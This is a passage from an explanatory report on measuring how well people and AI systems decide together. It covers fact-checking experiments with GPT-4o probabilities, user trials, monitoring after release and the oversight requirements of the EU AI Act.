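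| AI agrees with her when she is confident | 75% | 50% |
| Cases right under the threshold rule | 860 | 880 |
| Cases right under the probabilistic rule | 840 | 830 |

Under the threshold rule, she follows the AI in all 400 unsure cases, so she gets 20 more right answers with the new version. Under the probabilistic rule, she follows the current AI in 300 of the 400 cases and the new one in only 200. With the new version, she is right in 170 of the 200 cases where she follows it and 120 of the 200 where she does not. Adding the 540 right answers from the other cases gives 830, ten fewer than with the current AI.

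Amin and colleagues suggest avoiding this loss with two models, one that imitates the person's judgement when she is confident and another that specialises in cases where she is unsure. In a test with images, this raised team accuracy by up to 9% compared with an ordinary AI. The test used real people's accuracy and confidence, but Amin and colleagues used their own formula to calculate how those people would respond to the advice. This test did not check the formula, so the result shows only how well the design would work if the formula is right.

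Some evidence contradicts the formula's assumption that people ignore advice when they are confident. In the chest X-ray experiment, the AI made radiologists less accurate in cases where they had been confident that a finding was absent, so they had not ignored the AI. If confident people respond to advice, an AI that imitates their judgement could also make them harder to correct when they are confidently wrong.

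### Using one experiment to predict another

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, gave a fitted model a harder test by using the results of one experiment to predict how people would perform in a second, where people and AI divided the work differently.

In July 2024, the researchers had 1,501 people each judge whether 30 statements based on Wikipedia were true or false. GPT-4o supplied a probability that each statement was true. The researchers adjusted these probabilities so that, for example, 70% of the statements rated at 70% were true. Participants always saw the probability, could search the web, and earned 35 cents for each correct answer.

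Agarwal and colleagues used the answers to plot how often people were right at each displayed probability. When the display showed 50%, which gives no hint either way, people were right 62% of the time. When it showed less than 33% or more than 69%, they would have done better by following the AI. They often overruled it because they were too sure of their own judgement.

To predict other designs from this curve, the researchers assumed that people's accuracy depends only on the probability displayed. Suppose a designer replaces every probability between 40% and 68% with their average, 57%. On the curve, people who see 57% are right 64% of the time, so they should be right on 64% of those statements. If the AI alone decides about statements it rates at 90%, it will be right on 90% of them. A design's predicted accuracy is the average of these accuracies over all the statements.

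Agarwal and colleagues used the curve to choose designs for the second experiment, and registered their choices in *A Sufficient Statistic for Designing and Evaluating Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) before running it. That September, 2,000 new participants judged eight statements under each of five designs:

| Design | Predicted accuracy | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| People decide without AI | 67.3% | 68.9% |
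| People decide and see the exact probability | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| People decide and see one of three probabilities (24%, 57% or 81%) | 73.2% | 72.5% |
| AI decides when it is confident, people decide the rest without AI | 74.8% | 74.7% |
| AI decides when it is confident, people decide the rest and see the exact probability | 75.1% | 74.9% |

Every prediction was within 1.6 percentage points of the result. The predictions ranked the designs correctly except for two that were 0.2 points apart, too close to distinguish. As the researchers had predicted, AI advice added almost nothing once the AI was deciding the cases it was confident about.

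A forecast based on people working without AI would have been much worse. It would have predicted that they would be right 61% of the time when the display showed 24%, and 74% of the time when it showed 81%. They were actually right 73% and 78% of the time, and the curve had predicted 73% and 79%.

The forecast was much less accurate about how much people gain from seeing the AI's probabilities, which a buyer might ask about first. Agarwal and colleagues predicted a gain of 6.2 percentage points over people working without AI, but measured only 3.5. Their errors for the two designs were small but in opposite directions, so subtracting one prediction from the other combined them into a larger error.

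The error has two causes. People did slightly worse in the second experiment than in the first, even with the same display. The statements GPT-4o was confident about were also somewhat easier for people, so the curve, which shows how people do on statements where the AI has nothing useful to add, underestimated how well they do alone. This is a mild form of the overlap between human and AI evidence that caused problems when the doctor used a lab report.

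### Whether a fitted formula carries over

A formula that fits one group can be badly wrong about another. When Agarwal and colleagues fitted the weighting formula from the chest X-ray study to their fact-checkers, they got a weight of 0.8 for the AI's evidence and 1.6 for the person's own, compared with 0.26 and about 0.9 for the radiologists. Suppose a claim is equally likely to be true or false, a person's own evidence suggests a 60% probability that it is true, and the AI's evidence suggests 80%. The person's final estimate would be 67% with the radiologists' weights and 85% with the fact-checkers'.

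In *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings–and How to Fix Them* (Krass, 2025), Moehring, who worked on both studies, says that radiologists learn how much to trust their own judgement from reading many X-rays, but neglect the AI's judgement. This plausibly explains the difference between the groups, but they also had different tasks, models and incentives. He also says that generative AI lacks the clear standard of ideal use that these studies rely on. Researchers can calculate how much a displayed probability of 80% should change someone's judgement, but they can't do the same for a page of medical advice.

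Agarwal and colleagues also used their curve to predict how well people would do with GPT-5.6 Sol, a model released two years after the experiment. With web search, the model alone judged 86.4% of the statements correctly. They predict that people who saw its probabilities and made every decision would judge 83.0% correctly. If people decided only the 13.9% of statements the AI was least sure about, and the AI decided the rest, accuracy would be 86.7%, hardly better than the AI alone.

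Nobody has tested these predictions on people. They assume that people would respond to a display of 80% from the new model exactly as they did to one from GPT-4o, and that two more years of using chatbots have not changed how people respond to them. The difference between 86.4% and 86.7% is also much smaller than the same method's errors in 2024.

### Trials with users

A trial measures what the team does, so it includes effects that nobody thought to put in a formula. Some trials are cheap. After three small pilot studies, Bean and colleagues collected their data in less than eight weeks and paid each of their 1,298 participants £2.25, or about £2,900 in total. Staff and software cost extra, but a company that can afford to develop a medical chatbot can afford such a trial.

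Testing teams on more realistic work takes more money and more of the participants' time. METR's first trial had 246 tasks averaging two hours each, which would come to about $74,000 at its rate of $150 an hour. The biology trial scheduled 39 sessions for each participant, and 25 of the 153 participants dropped out or missed too many sessions. Bean and colleagues recommend starting with written scenarios, where mistakes cannot hurt anyone, and testing a model in more realistic conditions only if it does well in the scenarios.

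A trial's result may be out of date by the time the trial ends. METR measured a slowdown with early-2025 tools and could not tell how far it still applied a year later. Results also differ between places, as they did between Kentucky and Dane County. Even with the same software in the same place, people's behaviour can change, as it did among Kentucky's judges. In the fact-checking experiments, accuracy with the same display fell by 1.2 percentage points in two months, although participants came from the same recruitment website.

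An organisation can still reuse part of an old trial when the AI is updated. Suppose the old AI was right in 80% of cases, and the team kept its answer in 95% of the cases where it was right and corrected it in 50% of the cases where it was wrong. The team's accuracy was then 86%. If the update raises the AI's accuracy to 90% and people respond as before, the team's accuracy will rise to 90.5%. But if they become less watchful and correct only 10% of the errors, it will be 86.5%, barely higher than before the update. The organisation could therefore test people again mainly on cases that the new version gets wrong, which costs less than repeating the whole trial. These should include cases that the old version got right, because users have learned to rely on the AI there.

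### Monitoring after release

Monitoring is the only one of these methods that follows real users for as long as they use the system. It can show that judges are returning to old habits or that programmers are approving code without comment. The organisation can collect much of the data automatically by recording the AI's output, the person's decision and, where possible, the person's judgement before seeing the output.

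The difficulty is finding out who was right. A hospital learns quickly whether a patient it treated had pneumonia, but it may never learn about a disease that both the doctor and the AI missed. It can have specialists review a random sample of cases, including those where the doctor and the AI agreed, because reviewing only disagreements would miss the AI errors that the doctor accepted.

The AI's errors may also be too rare for the hospital to detect a change quickly. Suppose an AI is wrong in one case in ten, and the share of its errors that doctors correct falls from 70% to 60%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this fall at the usual level of significance, the hospital would need about 350 of the AI's errors from before the fall and 350 from after. To find that many errors in a random sample, it would have to establish the right answer in about 7,000 cases. It could detect the change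 sooner by occasionally giving doctors test cases that the AI is known to get wrong, as in the tests that Morey and colleagues recommend, though doctors may be more careful if they recognise the tests.

Monitoring also lacks a comparison group. If diagnoses improve after a hospital installs an AI, better scanners or healthier patients may be the reason. To create a comparison group, the hospital could switch the AI off for a small random share of cases, much as the software in the kidney trials recorded some alerts without displaying them. Withholding the AI is easy to justify while nobody knows whether it helps, but becomes harder once there is good evidence that it does.

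### What rules require

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Those who oversee a system must be able to understand what it can and cannot do, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware that they may tend to over-rely on the output, which the article calls automation bias.

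These duties do not apply yet. An amending law that came into force in July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act itself lists as high-risk, including some in courts, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already fall under EU safety laws.

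Article 14 sets no minimum for the share of errors that people should catch. A developer could give users clear information, a warning about automation bias and an override button without knowing whether they would use the button in the right cases. The emphasis on over-reliance may also be wrong for some teams. The radiologists and fact-checkers gave the AI's evidence too little weight compared with their own, so warning them about over-reliance could have made them less accurate.

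The 2022 Turing Institute report by Taddeo and colleagues calls for procedures to audit human-machine teams as well as AI systems. It also recommends standards for assembling these teams and certificates for how predictable the AI is. These proposals are for national security agencies and are not law. An audit of a team would need evidence from people using the system, such as the results of a trial, because testing the model alone cannot show which errors its users will correct.

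Taddeo and colleagues also propose adapting the principle from safety regulation that risk should be "as low as reasonably practical". This means that an organisation has to keep reducing risk until a further reduction would cost far more than it is worth. Suppose an intelligence agency could have a second analyst check every alert from its software. The agency should probably pay for this if it would prevent 20 wrongful investigations a year, but if the second analyst would nearly always agree with the first and prevent only one, the money might do more good elsewhere. The agency therefore has to predict how its analysts will behave before it can apply the principle. Taddeo and colleagues acknowledge that the principle would not be enough without further policy, guidance and training, and argue that organisations should accept less risk when decisions have more serious consequences.
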